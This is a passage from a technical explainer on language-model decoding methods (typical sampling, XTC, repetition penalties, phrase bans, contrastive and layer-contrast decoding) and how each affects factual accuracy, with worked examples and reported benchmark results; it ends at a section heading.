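Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, proposed a rule inspired by research on human communication. Speakers want to convey information efficiently and be understood, so they tend to avoid very predictable words, which convey almost nothing, and very surprising ones, which may confuse the listener.

Surprisal measures how much information a token conveys. Meister and colleagues therefore suggest that each token in natural-sounding text should have a surprisal close to the model's expected surprisal, which is the entropy. They give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would be astonished, because a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

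The researchers checked the idea by computing surprisal and entropy for human-written text, and found that the differences between the two clustered tightly around zero. The tight clustering supports the idea. The near-zero average is weak evidence, since any model with accurate probabilities would produce it.

Typical sampling applies it in four steps:

1. Compute the entropy H of the next-token distribution.
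2. Rank the tokens by the distance |−log pᵢ − H|, smallest first.
3. Keep tokens in that order until their total probability reaches at least τ.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and sample.

Typical sampling and nucleus sampling both keep tokens until their combined probability reaches a set total. Nucleus sampling ranks tokens by probability, so it always keeps the most probable one, which typical sampling can exclude.

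### When the rule excludes the top token

The table shows two invented distributions. It uses natural logarithms, which measure surprisal in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Probabilities | Entropy | Distance of top token | Distance of each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 2.60 |
| 0.4 and six at 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

In the first distribution, the most probable token ranks first. With τ at 0.5, typical sampling keeps only that token, so it gives the same result as greedy decoding. In the second, all six less probable tokens rank ahead of the most probable one. Five of them are enough to reach a total of 0.5, so typical sampling excludes the most probable token, which has a probability of 0.4.

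Suppose that each token in the second distribution is a complete answer and the probabilities are calibrated. Greedy decoding is then right 40% of the time. Typical sampling with τ = 0.5 is right 10% of the time, because every answer it can choose has a 10% chance of being right. Plain sampling is right 0.4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 22% of the time.

With τ = 0.95, the six less probable tokens have a total probability of only 0.6, so the rule has to add the top token. It then keeps all seven, and accuracy is 22%, the same as for plain sampling.

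Typical sampling can exclude the top token only if the probabilities of the other tokens add up to at least τ, so a top token with a probability above 1 − τ is always kept. At τ = 0.95, this keeps every top token above 5%, while at τ = 0.2 it guarantees only those above 80%. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on τ, so a claim about typical sampling is hard to interpret unless it states the value used.

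Excluding the top token can also help. In the telephone example, the entropy is 2.06 bits, and the tokens closest to it are "Bell" (2.32 bits) and "Alexander" (1.74 bits). Together they have a probability of exactly 0.5. With τ = 0.5, the rule therefore excludes "Thomas" and always produces the right inventor's name. But if the correct answer to a question with the same probabilities began with "Thomas", the rule would always produce a wrong answer.

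### Tests of typical sampling

Meister and colleagues tested the rule on stories written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on news summaries written by BART, a smaller model trained for that task. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method from 1 to 5, judging the stories on fluency, coherence and interest, and the summaries on fluency and relevance. Nobody rated whether the summaries were faithful to the articles.

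| Method | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Beam search | – | 4.35 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |

The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03, so most of these differences could be noise. Typical sampling produced less repetition than nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, but about as much as with p = 0.95.

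In preliminary tests, the best value of τ was 0.2 for stories and 0.95 for summaries. Summaries have to agree with a source, and a τ of 0.95 almost never excludes a probable token. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, had the highest rating for summaries. Both results fit the view that avoiding predictable words is riskier when the content has to be right, though the ratings don't test this directly.

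Few researchers seem to have measured typical sampling's factual accuracy. The clearest comparison comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested REAL sampling against 13 existing methods, including typical sampling, on FactualityPrompts. They plotted factuality against diversity over a range of settings and gave no separate figure for typical sampling. REAL sampling produced more factual text than typical sampling at every level of diversity. They also concluded that most existing methods do not consistently beat top-p. In the first version of the paper, they report a similar overall trend when checking three generated sentences instead of one.

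This comparison gives no sign that typical sampling improves factual accuracy. A hybrid that uses greedy decoding when entropy is low and typical sampling when entropy is high did somewhat better, outperforming top-p at high levels of diversity. But the hybrid still picks the most probable token when entropy is low, so the result doesn't show that typical sampling itself made the text more accurate.

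### XTC: excluding the top choices

The XTC sampler (short for "Exclude Top Choices") bars probable tokens more directly. It is available in several popular programs for running open models. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Find every token whose probability is at least a set threshold, such as 0.1.
2. If fewer than two tokens qualify, change nothing.
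3. Otherwise, with a set chance, remove all the qualifying tokens except the least probable one.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and sample, with the tokens below the threshold still available.

The second step protects facts the model is sure of, but it also means that XTC can't correct a confident error.

XTC does act when several tokens are plausible, and its effect on accuracy then depends on the threshold. The table shows XTC applied to the telephone example, assuming step 3 always removes tokens.

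| Threshold | Tokens removed | Chance of "Alexander" or "Bell" |
|---|---|---|
| XTC off | None | 50% |
| 0.25 | Thomas | 77% |
| 0.15 | Thomas, Alexander | 57% |
| 0.10 | Thomas, Alexander, Bell | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.25, XTC removes only the false name. At 0.10, it also removes the right name, and the model writes "Elisha" two-thirds of the time. No single threshold would suit every question, because the right answer's rank varies.

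XTC can greatly reduce a calibrated model's accuracy. In the earlier example, with answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, greedy decoding was right 60% of the time and plain sampling 46%. XTC with a threshold of 0.1 leaves only the third answer, so accuracy falls to 10%. If XTC removes tokens only half the time, accuracy averages 28%.

Keeping the least probable candidate produces the most varied text. Weidmann and colleagues measured variety as the share of word pairs in a text that are distinct. In one test, this share was 0.31 without XTC, 0.43 when they removed only the top token, and 0.49 with the full rule. However, the full rule also discards more of the model's high-probability answers, which makes XTC riskier for factual accuracy.

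XTC works well for creative writing, its intended use. Weidmann and colleagues had 150 crowdworkers compare stories and other creative writing by Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with and without XTC. The workers judged the XTC version more creative in 62% of comparisons and less creative in 21%. They rated its quality at least as high as that of ordinary sampling in 84%.

Their other tests covered following instructions, writing code and extracting data, but not factual recall. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary sampling. It fell to 80.8% when XTC removed tokens a quarter of the time and to 79.5% when it did so half the time. A temperature of 1.15, which increased variety by about as much as the stronger of these settings, reduced accuracy to 72.4%. This suggests that XTC does less damage than flattening the whole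 distribution. However, the IFEval results don't include the setting the crowdworkers judged, in which XTC acts at every opportunity.

XTC more clearly harmed results when the output had to be exact. Code results deteriorated significantly once the chance of removing tokens exceeded 15%, and the limit for extracting structured data was 20%. Of these tasks, extraction is the closest to factual accuracy, because the model has to copy the right values from a text. These results and the arithmetic both support Weidmann and colleagues' advice against using XTC for high-stakes factual tasks.

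### Repetition penalties

Other rules penalise words that have already appeared. The usual repetition penalty divides a token's raw score by a constant slightly above 1 if the score is positive, and multiplies the score by it if negative. This discourages loops, but accurate text often has to repeat a name or number exactly.

Suppose a model has written that Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and must now give the year again. For simplicity, this example treats each year as one token. The model gives "1876" a raw score of 20 and the only other candidate, "1877", a score of 17.

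| Penalty | Score of "1876" | Chance of "1876" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 95% |
| 1.05 | 19.05 | 89% |
| 1.2 | 16.67 | 42% |

With a repetition penalty of 1.2, even greedy decoding writes the wrong year. The penalty lowers the score of the correct year because it already appears in the text, but not that of the wrong year, which is new. The model's underlying confidence in the date has not fallen. Many programs also count tokens in the prompt, so the penalty can apply the first time a model copies a figure from a document.

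A more selective version is called DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"). According to *Common Settings*, a guide to SillyTavern, a program for chatting with language models, DRY penalises a token that would make the end of the text repeat an earlier sequence. It therefore usually leaves a single repeated word alone, but it can penalise repeating a long name or number.

If the penalty grows with the length of the repeated text, longer strings are more likely to be copied incorrectly. Suppose the model is repeating an eight-token serial number, and the penalty subtracts 0.8 from a token's raw score after two matching tokens and grows by a factor of 1.75 with each further match. Before the last token, seven have matched, so the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75⁵, or about 13. That makes the correct final token roughly 500,000 times less probable relative to its rivals, enough to put another token ahead of it in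 almost every case.

SillyTavern lets users list sequences, such as names, that DRY should allow to recur. This works for a story with a fixed cast but is less practical for factual questions, because the user often doesn't know which names and numbers the answer will need.

### Banning stock phrases

Clichés and the most probable words don't fully overlap, so *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) identifies overused phrases by comparing how often models and people write them. In creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text.

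The simplest way to suppress a word is to ban its first token, but that also blocks other words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" blocks every word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting until a complete banned phrase appears. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

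p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s),

where s sets the strength of the ban from 0 to 1. The sampler uses min-p to remove implausible replacements. If it draws the same token again, it lets the phrase stand.

An example from Paech and colleagues shows why this exception matters for accuracy. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable, so min-p removes it and the essay keeps the right word.

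With s = 0.4, the same calculation reduces "Tapestry" to 0.000099, and "Mural" becomes five times as probable. The essay would then probably name the wrong art form. Paech and colleagues nevertheless found that s = 0.4 worked well in practice, suppressing about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary writing while allowing them when the prompt asked for them. That test doesn't cover words that a correct answer needs but the prompt doesn't mention. For instance, Elara is also a moon of Jupiter, and a full ban would force a model listing Jupiter's moons to omit it or call it something else.

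In the main experiment, the sampler removed every banned phrase, and GPT-5 rated the resulting stories slightly higher than the originals. Banning the phrases' first tokens instead reduced the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list had 8,000 entries. The rating criteria were coherence, repetition, formatting and overall quality, so these results don't measure factual accuracy.

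Paech and colleagues tested knowledge in models they had trained to avoid the phrases, not in models using the sampler. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gemma 3 12B scored 59.0% before this training. It scored 55.9% after training with a list of 2,000 phrases, 56.5% with 4,000 and 59.2% with 8,000. Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, trained with lists of 1,000, each lost 0.2 points or less. The longest list didn't lower Gemma's score, so the number of banned phrases doesn't explain the losses with the shorter lists. Multiple-choice answers rarely require a stock phrase, so the test can detect damage to a model's knowledge but not the errors that a ban causes when the model writes freely.

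## Subtracting a weaker model or a less informed prediction

XTC and typical sampling can exclude a predictable word without evidence that it is wrong. Contrastive decoding uses a second, worse prediction as evidence, which improves accuracy only if the two predictions differ mostly in the knowledge they reflect.

### How contrastive decoding chooses a token

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model (the expert) with a small one from the same family (the amateur). For each new token, the program works as follows:

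1. Run both models on the text so far. This gives every token a probability p⁺ from the expert and p⁻ from the amateur.
2. Discard every token for which p⁺ is less than m times the expert's highest probability. This is the plausibility constraint, and Li and colleagues set m to 0.1.
3. Score each remaining token by log p⁺ − log p⁻, which equals log(p⁺/p⁻).
4. Choose the token with the highest score, or use beam search to find the sequence with the highest total.

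The plausibility constraint is the same rule as min-p, and the method fails without it. In one example, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability was about 37,500 times smaller, so this token had the highest ratio of all. The ratio can also be too low for a correct token that both models predict confidently. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio is close to 1, which is lower than the ratio for many bad continuations. The constraint removes "NetMessage" in the first case and leaves "orn" as the only candidate in the second. When Li and colleagues dropped the constraint, an automatic measure of similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

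O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a gentler score that keeps some of the expert's own ranking:

p⁺ × (p⁺/p⁻)^α.

This is the general form from the first section, with α as the strength of the correction. At α = 0, picking the highest-scoring token is greedy decoding. As α grows, the ratio gets more weight, and in the limit only the ratio matters, as in the original method.

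### Why this is not a form of randomness

Unlike a higher temperature, contrastive decoding can change the ranking of candidate tokens, and it does so without any random draw. It penalises tokens that have a high probability under a worse predictor, rather than penalising all probable tokens. The worse predictor's probabilities add information that the expert model's own distribution doesn't contain.

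If the amateur gives every token the same probability, dividing by that probability changes nothing, and the method reduces to picking the expert's top token. So everything contrastive decoding adds comes from the amateur's particular mistakes. An amateur whose mistakes are unrelated to the expert's helps little. When Li and colleagues used an amateur that predicted each word from only the previous two, text quality fell.

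### One success and one failure

The table gives two invented cases, in which all other tokens are too improbable to pass the plausibility constraint.

| Case | Answer | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Gentler score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | False | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Success | True | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Failure | True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Failure | False | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.22 |

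In the successful case, greedy decoding would choose the false answer. The amateur gives that answer an even higher probability than the expert does, so the ratio of expert to amateur probability is below 1. The true answer has a much higher ratio, so it is chosen instead.

In the failure case, greedy decoding would have chosen the true answer, but the original method chooses a false one. Both models assign the true answer the same probability, so its ratio is 1, while the false answer is five times as probable under the expert as under the amateur. The plausibility constraint doesn't exclude the false answer, because its probability of 0.10 is above the cut-off, which is 0.05 when m = 0.1.

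The gentler score gets both cases right at any α between about 0.29 and 1, including 0.5. Raising m to 0.25 would also work, since it excludes the false answer in the failed case and keeps the true one in the successful case. However, a weaker correction fixes fewer errors, and a stricter constraint excludes more true answers.

Contrastive decoding extends the trend in the odds from the amateur to the expert, as if predicting what a still better model would say. In the success, the true answer is a tenth as probable as the false one for the amateur and three-fifths as probable for the expert. In the failure, the true answer is 25 times as probable as the false one for the amateur but only 5 times as probable for the expert, so extending the trend lowers the true answer's odds further. Popular misconceptions could produce this second trend. On TruthfulQA, larger models of the GPT-3 era were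 usually less truthful than smaller ones, so subtracting a small model from a large one could make a misconception more likely.

The constraint also prevents the subtraction from correcting confident errors. With m = 0.1, a top token with a probability above 0.91 is always the only candidate, because the other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability. At this setting, the constraint excludes any token whose raw score is more than 2.3 below the top token's. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct token's score was 9.79 below on average.

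### Better prose, better reasoning, worse recall

Li and colleagues wanted to improve open-ended writing. They used contrastive decoding to continue news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The weaker "amateur" models had about a hundredth as many parameters, or somewhat more. Human judges preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

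The main tests measured coherence, fluency and diversity, not factual accuracy, and coherent text can be wrong. One of the paper's sample texts continues an article about a 1991 *Sonic the Hedgehog* game. It stays on topic, unlike the nucleus sample, which drifts into an email about music. But it describes the game as a 1992 expansion pack for *Sonic CD*, which came out in 1993.

O'Brien and Lewis tested accuracy directly. Their expert was LLaMA-65B, an open Meta model trained only to predict text, and their amateur had 1.5 billion parameters. They set α to 0.5 and m to 0.1.

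| Test | What it requires | Greedy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths with written reasoning | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Recall of science facts | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| TriviaQA | Recall of trivia | 72.2% | 69.9% |

Reasoning improved by almost 6 points, while both tests of factual recall fell by about 2. The drop on TriviaQA doesn't seem to come from unfair grading. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong under each method and found that nearly half were right, but the corrected estimates, 85.8% and 83.7%, are about as far apart as the original scores.

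Some findings suggest why the two kinds of task differ. On maths problems, contrastive decoding copied less text from the question. In a check of 100 problems, its answers had fewer missing steps and fewer misreadings of the question, but more arithmetic errors (8 against 4). It gave no consistent benefit when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Small models are more prone to copying the question or skipping steps, so subtracting a small model suppresses both. A one-line answer about a capital city involves neither problem, and if the small model also knows the capital, the subtraction lowers the right answer's score.

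The gain on maths also depended heavily on the settings. At α = 1, LLaMA-65B's score fell to 44.6%, well below greedy decoding. The score also fell, to 49.9%, when a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model replaced the small amateur, although a version of that model saved a tenth of the way through training worked very well (57.0%).

### More truthful answers, or more refusals?

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger improvement in truthfulness. It introduced layer contrast (see the next section) and ran ordinary contrastive decoding for comparison, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur. The models wrote open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, which counts refusals as truthful, so the last two columns subtract refusals from the truthful answers.

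| Expert | Truthful, ordinary | Truthful, contrastive | Refused, ordinary | Refused, contrastive | True answers, ordinary | True answers, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% | 55.3% | 6.7% | 20.3% | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% | 81.5% | 38.1% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% | 75.0% | 19.1% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 30.4% |

For LLaMA-65B, the truthful share rose by 24.8 points and refusals rose by 25.5 points. The share of questions that got a false answer halved, from 49.8% to 25.0%, which helps someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But the share that got a true answer hardly changed, and LLaMA-33B gave clearly fewer true answers than before.

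Chuang and colleagues also report a combined score for answers that are both truthful and informative, which for LLaMA-65B rose from 34.8% with ordinary decoding to 43.4% with contrastive decoding. The two figures don't seem comparable. The contrastive score equals the truthful share multiplied by the informative share (75.0% × 57.9%), as do the scores for the other two expert models. Multiplying is valid only if truthful answers are as likely to be informative as false ones, but refusals are truthful and uninformative. The score for ordinary decoding is well below the corresponding product and almost exactly matches the informative share minus the false share. The same subtraction for contrastive decoding gives 32.9%, a slight fall.

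When the models had to rank listed answers and could not refuse, the improvement disappeared. The share of questions on which the best true answer outranked every false one fell from 28.3% to 24.4% for LLaMA-13B and from 30.8% to 29.3% for LLaMA-65B, but rose from 31.7% to 33.0% for LLaMA-33B. A smaller amateur model might have done better, since O'Brien and Lewis found that a 7-billion-parameter amateur was too large for maths.

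In a test of biographies, contrastive decoding instead reduced refusals. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used FActScore, which splits each biography into short claims and checks them against a reference source. With Llama 2 70B Chat as the expert and the 7B version as the amateur, the share of requests that got a biography rose from 50.5% to 62.2%, but the share of claims that were true fell from 64.4% to 60.3%. Multiplying these figures by the average number of claims gives about 31% more true claims and 56% more false ones.

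Both results make sense if contrastive decoding exaggerates the differences between the large model and the small one. In Chuang and colleagues' test, LLaMA-7B refused 2.9% of the questions, fewer than any of the larger models, so the contrast increased refusals. On biographies, the 7B chat model answered less often than the 70B one (37.5% against 50.5%), so the contrast increased answers. The two chat models' claims were almost equally accurate, at 63.8% and 64.4%, so there was little difference in accuracy to exaggerate.

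Supplying the relevant fact doesn't remove the problem. In Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Llama 2 chat models continued conversations with relevant knowledge in the prompt, and GPT-4 judged 200 replies per setting. Contrastive decoding with a 1.3-billion-parameter amateur model produced a lower share of factual replies than greedy decoding in all eight combinations of model and test set. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 11 points; in one combination, 79.5% of replies were factual with contrastive decoding and 87.0% with greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding also had a lower share than nucleus sampling in seven of the eight combinations. The paper proposes a rival method, but its comparison of greedy and contrastive decoding agrees with the results on recall and biographies.

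### Subtracting a model trained to be wrong

A small model differs from a large one in many ways unrelated to truth. Induce-then-contrast decoding tries to isolate the relevant difference by training a model of the same size on false answers and subtracting its predictions. *HICD* (2025) applies the same subtraction but produces the bad predictions by disrupting the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

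Guo and colleagues argue that training on a fixed list of falsehoods teaches the amateur only those kinds of error. Their method, DHI, uses true answers and trains the amateur to avoid the tokens that state the fact but still write the rest of the sentence. During training, they also prevent later words from drawing on those tokens, so that the false part doesn't corrupt what follows. They trained the amateur on 9,196 questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o had expanded into a full sentence. Training had collapsed with short answers because the amateur had to avoid every token in them.

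The printed training formula appears to have a sign error. As written, it weakens the reward for the correct token but never penalises it. The description and results fit a version that adds a penalty proportional to a small constant, which worked best at 0.05.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The TruthfulQA columns use the multiple-choice version, and the last three columns come from FActScore.

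| Method | Best true answer ranked first | Probability on true answers | Biographies written | Claims per biography | Claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.6% | 54.6% | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| Induce-then-contrast | 40.5% | 69.7% | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |
| DHI | 41.9% | 72.6% | 41.2% | 49.9 | 68.1% |

The biographies are good evidence that DHI improved factual accuracy. With DHI, the model wrote more biographies, each contained more claims, and a larger share of the claims were true, so refusals and vagueness can't explain the improvement. The gain was modest, at 4.3 points, and the amateur model for this test was trained on 3,500 biographies into which ChatGPT had inserted falsehoods. Because the test also used biographies, the result may not carry over to other subjects.

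On TruthfulQA, the probability on true answers rose by 18 points, but the share of questions where the best true answer ranked first rose by only 4.3 points, or about 35 of the 817 questions. Subtracting one set of scores from another can widen the gaps between answers without changing their order, which moves the first measure much more than the second, but only the order affects which answer the model would choose.

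Training the amateur to be wrong may not be the main source of the gain either. Guo and colleagues also tried setting the penalty to zero, which they say makes the amateur behave like a standard language model. The average of three TruthfulQA measures was still 49.8, compared with 40.1 for greedy decoding and 53.2 for the full method. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore remained without training the amateur to be wrong. This may be because the amateur started from the base version of Llama 2, while the expert was the chat version, so the subtraction also amplified whatever the chat training had changed.

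### Subtracting the prediction made without the document

When a prompt contains a document, the amateur can be the same model predicting without the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) call this context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. It favours words that the document makes more likely and penalises words that were already likely without it.

Suppose a document wrongly credits Elisha Gray with the telephone patent. With the document, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "Bell" and 0.40 to "Gray". Without it, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.05. At α = 1, "Bell" scores 0.55 × (0.55/0.80) = 0.38 and "Gray" scores 0.40 × (0.40/0.05) = 3.2, so the answer changes from "Bell" to "Gray", which matches the document but is wrong. If the document corrected an outdated belief, the same calculation would make the answer more accurate.

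*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) re-tested context-aware decoding on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing it with ordinary sampling and the paper's own method. All scores measure agreement with the answer in the passage.

| Test | The passage gives | Sampling | Context-aware | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | An altered answer | 56.9 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
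| FaithEval | A false answer | 63.6 | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| NQ-Original | The true answer | 76.0 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| SQuAD | The true answer | 84.5 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| HotpotQA | The true answer, among distracting paragraphs | 63.5 | 60.8 | 63.8 |

All of context-aware decoding's substantial gains came on passages that contradict the facts. A higher score on FaithEval means that the models chose false answers more often, which follows the prompt but makes them less factually accurate. On the three tests with true passages, where answers faithful to the passage are also accurate, the average score fell by 2.1 points. Doubling the strength of the correction increased that loss to 7.7 points.

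The losses on true passages follow from the formula. If the model already gives the answer a high probability without the document, the document hardly raises it, so other words from the document gain more. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man* and was given a passage containing the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary sampling produced the actor's name, but context-aware decoding produced "Zooey Rice". The worked example showed the same failure, with the small model in place of the uninformed prediction.

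Lee, Park and Lim reduce the problem by subtracting two predictions. One is made from the same passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other keeps the original instruction but uses an unrelated passage. Changing the instruction matters mainly when the passage contradicts what the model has memorised, so the program can subtract the first prediction at full strength and the second at half strength. This raised the average score on true passages by 0.8 points, but generation took about three times as long as usual. The method still makes a model more likely to repeat a false passage, and Lee, Park and Lim advise checking retrieved documents first.

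#### Mutual information in summaries

Summarisation researchers had used the same subtraction earlier. When a summarisation model is uncertain, it tends to produce words that are common in any summary. Subtracting the prediction made without the document favours words that the document makes more likely, an increase measured by pointwise mutual information.

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, apply the penalty only when the entropy of the next-token distribution is above a threshold. The score is then

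log P(word | document, summary so far) − λ × log P(word | summary so far),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Below the threshold, the program uses the first term alone. The reason for the threshold, as *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) explains, is that summarisers tend to hallucinate when entropy is high. It also protects words that both predictions agree on, such as the second half of "unicorn".

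A summary should be faithful to its document. Subtracting a smaller summariser's predictions worked poorly for Li and colleagues, whose summaries matched the reference texts less well than those from ordinary beam search. Their explanation is that the small summariser's most probable output is also good, which leaves few mistakes to subtract.

### Subtracting the dominant association

The remedy for overshadowing removes a single word from the prompt instead of a whole document. In the earlier example, a model asked for a famous singer gave the name of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. If hiding "singer" barely changes the prediction, the model was neglecting that word. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this test to find neglected words before the model answers. The program can then subtract the prediction made without "singer",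 which makes Kim's name less likely and names that depend on that word more likely.

Zhang and colleagues compared a version called CoDA with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. The greedy figures were calculated from the reported gains.

| Test | Greedy | CoDA | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8% | 41.9% | The ending that the prompt asks for |
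| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 26.8% | The altered answer in the passage |
| Overshadowing, time | 41.4% | 65.0% | The answer that fits the neglected condition |
| Overshadowing, synthetic | 20.8% | 46.8% | The answer that fits the neglected condition |

These gains are large, but most are not gains in factual accuracy. MemoTrap tests whether a model can follow an instruction to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, so the right response departs from the usual wording. On NQ-Swap, the response scored as correct is usually factually false. The two overshadowing sets come closest to testing factual errors like the Kim Jong Un one, but their questions were chosen because a common association competes with a rarer one. They therefore can't show how often the method would make an answer wrong when the common association is correct.

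Also, the method can only amplify knowledge the model has. If the word "singer" raises the probability of the wrong singer, the subtraction will favour that name.

### Subtracting only where the model is uncertain

*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an uncertainty threshold to written reasoning. It measures confidence at each step as the average surprisal of the few most probable tokens. The average is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the others then have very high surprisal. When several tokens are about equally probable, the average is low.

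The amateur is the same model given a copy of its own reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. Without those tokens, its next prediction becomes vaguer. The program subtracts this vaguer prediction only at steps where confidence is low compared with the recent text.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 73.75% to 78.75%. Averaged over eight attempts at the 30 problems, the gain is one and a half problems per attempt. The method beat ordinary sampling on all four competitions for each of the three main models, and it also shortened the answers to the AIME problems. A rival method that also intervenes only at selected tokens did better in three of those twelve comparisons and tied in one. Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds on the 2025 AIME, so the scores on the other three competitions are a fairer test.

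All of these problems are mathematical, and O'Brien and Lewis's experiment gives reason not to expect the same gain on factual questions. Restricting the subtraction to uncertain steps would leave confident errors unchanged, along with confident correct answers. At uncertain steps, the outcome would still depend on whether the damaged reasoning favours the false answer more than the intact reasoning does, and there is no reason to expect this for a fact the model never learned.

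## Subtracting the model's own earlier layers

Contrastive decoding needs a second model, and its results depend heavily on which one researchers choose. Layer contrast needs no second model because it takes the worse prediction from an earlier layer of the same model.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

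A program can carry out that last step after any layer. If h is the hidden state after a given layer and W is the unembedding matrix, the prediction read from that layer is

softmax(hW).

Researchers call this technique the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a raw score). The distribution it produces isn't always meaningful. Ordinary training rewards only the last layer's prediction, so an earlier layer may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

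### How DoLa chooses a token

The best-known layer contrast is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is based on the idea that a model's earlier layers mostly handle grammar and general plausibility, while later layers add facts. In their example, about the capital of Washington state, the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. The probability of "Seattle", the state's largest city, stays similar at every layer, presumably because it is a plausible word in that position.

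For each new token, the program works as follows:

1. Compute the final prediction, and read further predictions from a set of candidate layers. In the 32-layer LLaMA 7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers of either the lower or the upper half. The researchers pick the half that does better on a separate set of questions.
2. Choose the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
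3. Apply the plausibility constraint, which discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
4. Score each remaining token by the logarithm of its final probability divided by its probability at the chosen layer.

Step 2 measures difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

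where each sum runs over all tokens. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no token in common.

The table applies these steps to invented probabilities for a model with only three tokens and two candidate layers.

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 8 |
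| the | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Divergence from final layer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | – |

Layer 16 differs more from the final layer, so DoLa uses it. Greedy decoding would have chosen "Seattle", but the ratio is higher for "Olympia", which has 87% of the probability after rescaling.

If the question had asked for the state's largest city and the probabilities were the same, DoLa would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The method therefore helps only when true answers gain probability in later layers than false ones do. Chuang and colleagues' evidence supports only the weaker claim that predictions of names keep changing until late layers. They ran LLaMA 7B on news sentences and recorded which layer's predictions differed most from the last layer's. That layer was in the upper half of the model for 59% of the tokens in names, but for only 22% of other tokens. Because "Seattle"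 and "Olympia" are both names, this result doesn't show that the correct one would rise later.

### The original results

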